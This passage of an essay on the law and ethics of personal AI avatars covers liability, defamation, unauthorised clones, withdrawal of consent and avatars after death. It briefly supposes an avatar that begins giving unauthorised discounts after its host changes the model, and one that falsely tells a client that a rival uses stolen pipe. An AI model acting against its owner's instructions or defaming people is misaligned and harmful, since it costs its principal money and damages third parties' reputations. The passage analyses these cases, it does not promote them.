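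This matches Jurcys and colleagues' economic argument for a single owner, who both gains from a resource and bears its costs. But Robert doesn't control the base model. If the host changes it overnight and the avatar starts giving discounts, the host should bear the loss in the end. The client shouldn't have to work out whose fault it was, so the fairest arrangement is for Robert to answer to her and then recover the money from the host. He can recover it only if the host's terms allow such claims, which many software contracts limit.

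Defamation is less settled. In 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. An avatar's owner might find it harder to win on these grounds. If Robert's avatar says that a rival uses stolen copper pipe, the client may well believe it, because Robert knows the local trade.

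Robert's fault would depend on what he knew and did. A court would have more reason to hold him responsible if he left the avatar running after a complaint than if he hadn't known about the claim. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they offer little to a rival whose reputation has suffered or a client who has lost only money.

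### Avatars nobody authorised

Building an avatar of someone else takes little expertise. In the Personal Imitation Game, the avatar's owner supplied its descriptions, but an ex-partner or colleague who already has the person's messages could write them too.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, discusses the philosopher Paula Sweeney's example of John, who creates a chatbot of his former partner Abigail to carry on a kind of relationship with her. Sweeney thinks this is intuitively a form of harassment because it traps Abigail in a relationship she wanted to end. Kozlovski doubts that the law would help her if John used the chatbot only in private. In Europe, the household exemption might even shield him. Abigail may never find out, so in practice she would depend on John's friends telling him to stop, or on a host refusing to build such chatbots.

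Scammers can also use unauthorised copies for fraud. Kozlovski recounts how scammers used cloned voices to convince a couple that someone was holding the husband's parents at gunpoint, and got $750 from them. Fraud and extortion are already crimes, so a new law on avatars would add little here except perhaps duties for the companies whose tools the scammers use. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, so it wouldn't have covered either case.

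Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a notice system like the one in American copyright law, under which people could report "identity infringement" and have a clone removed. This could work for a public chatbot that uses someone's name. It would be harder to apply fairly to parody, and a politician might use it against critics. Fenwick and Jurcys would treat unauthorised duplication as identity theft. That description fits what scammers do, but it seems too broad for a student who makes a parody of a professor and labels it as such.

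### Withdrawing consent

An avatar's owner may change their mind about having one. Kozlovski uses CarynAI to ask whether Marjorie should be able to remove it on her own decision, even after users had formed attachments to it. One user had spent thousands of dollars on it and credited it with helping him manage post-traumatic stress.

Those users deserve notice and a refund of anything they haven't used. They have no right to keep her avatar running, just as readers can't make a columnist keep writing. The only strong reason to delay the shutdown is safety, for example if a user in distress relies on the avatar, and a short handover to a person would deal with that better than keeping it running against her will.

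Conflicts are harder to resolve when a company has paid for the avatar. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but a company may claim to be using the data under a contract instead. Khaby Lame's deal was meant to run for 36 months, and a buyer would be unlikely to pay for an avatar that the person could withdraw the next day. One compromise would let the person stop the avatar at any time but require them to compensate the company for breaking the agreement. The person would still have the right to stop, but might not feel free to do so if they had already spent the money.

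Stopping an avatar doesn't delete its data, and an owner who can't inspect the host's servers has to trust the host to have deleted every copy.

### After the owner dies

An agent's authority to act for someone normally ends when that person dies. Robert's avatar should therefore stop accepting kitchen jobs as soon as he dies, even if his family keeps it to talk to.

The law on his likeness would depend on where he lived. California restricts commercial use of some people's names, voices and likenesses for 70 years after death, while the Danish proposal would protect them for 50. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, though countries can make their own rules. It does cover the living people whose messages are in his archive, so his daughter might inherit the laptop without the right to let a company use what his friends wrote.

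Kozlovski separates avatars that people agreed to before they died from those that others make afterwards. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 150 stories for an avatar that his family could talk to. He clearly consented to that use, but his consent wouldn't cover using the avatar to sell insurance. Kozlovski also mentions proposals for a "do not bot me" clause in the wills of people who want no avatar.

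Without the person's help, designers have to guess what the person was like, and the avatar may take on the base model's politeness. When Kozlovski asked a chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about the Holocaust, the chatbot called it tragic and said "we" had worked hard to put it behind us. Himmler would hardly have said this. He is an extreme case, but a family might similarly get a version of Robert who never lost his temper.

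If the avatar were ordinary property, his heirs could license it to a rival firm, and his creditors might ask for it to be sold. He would do better to name someone who can switch it off and to write down who may talk to it and for how long. His brother, who knows how bad his temper can be, might be a good choice.
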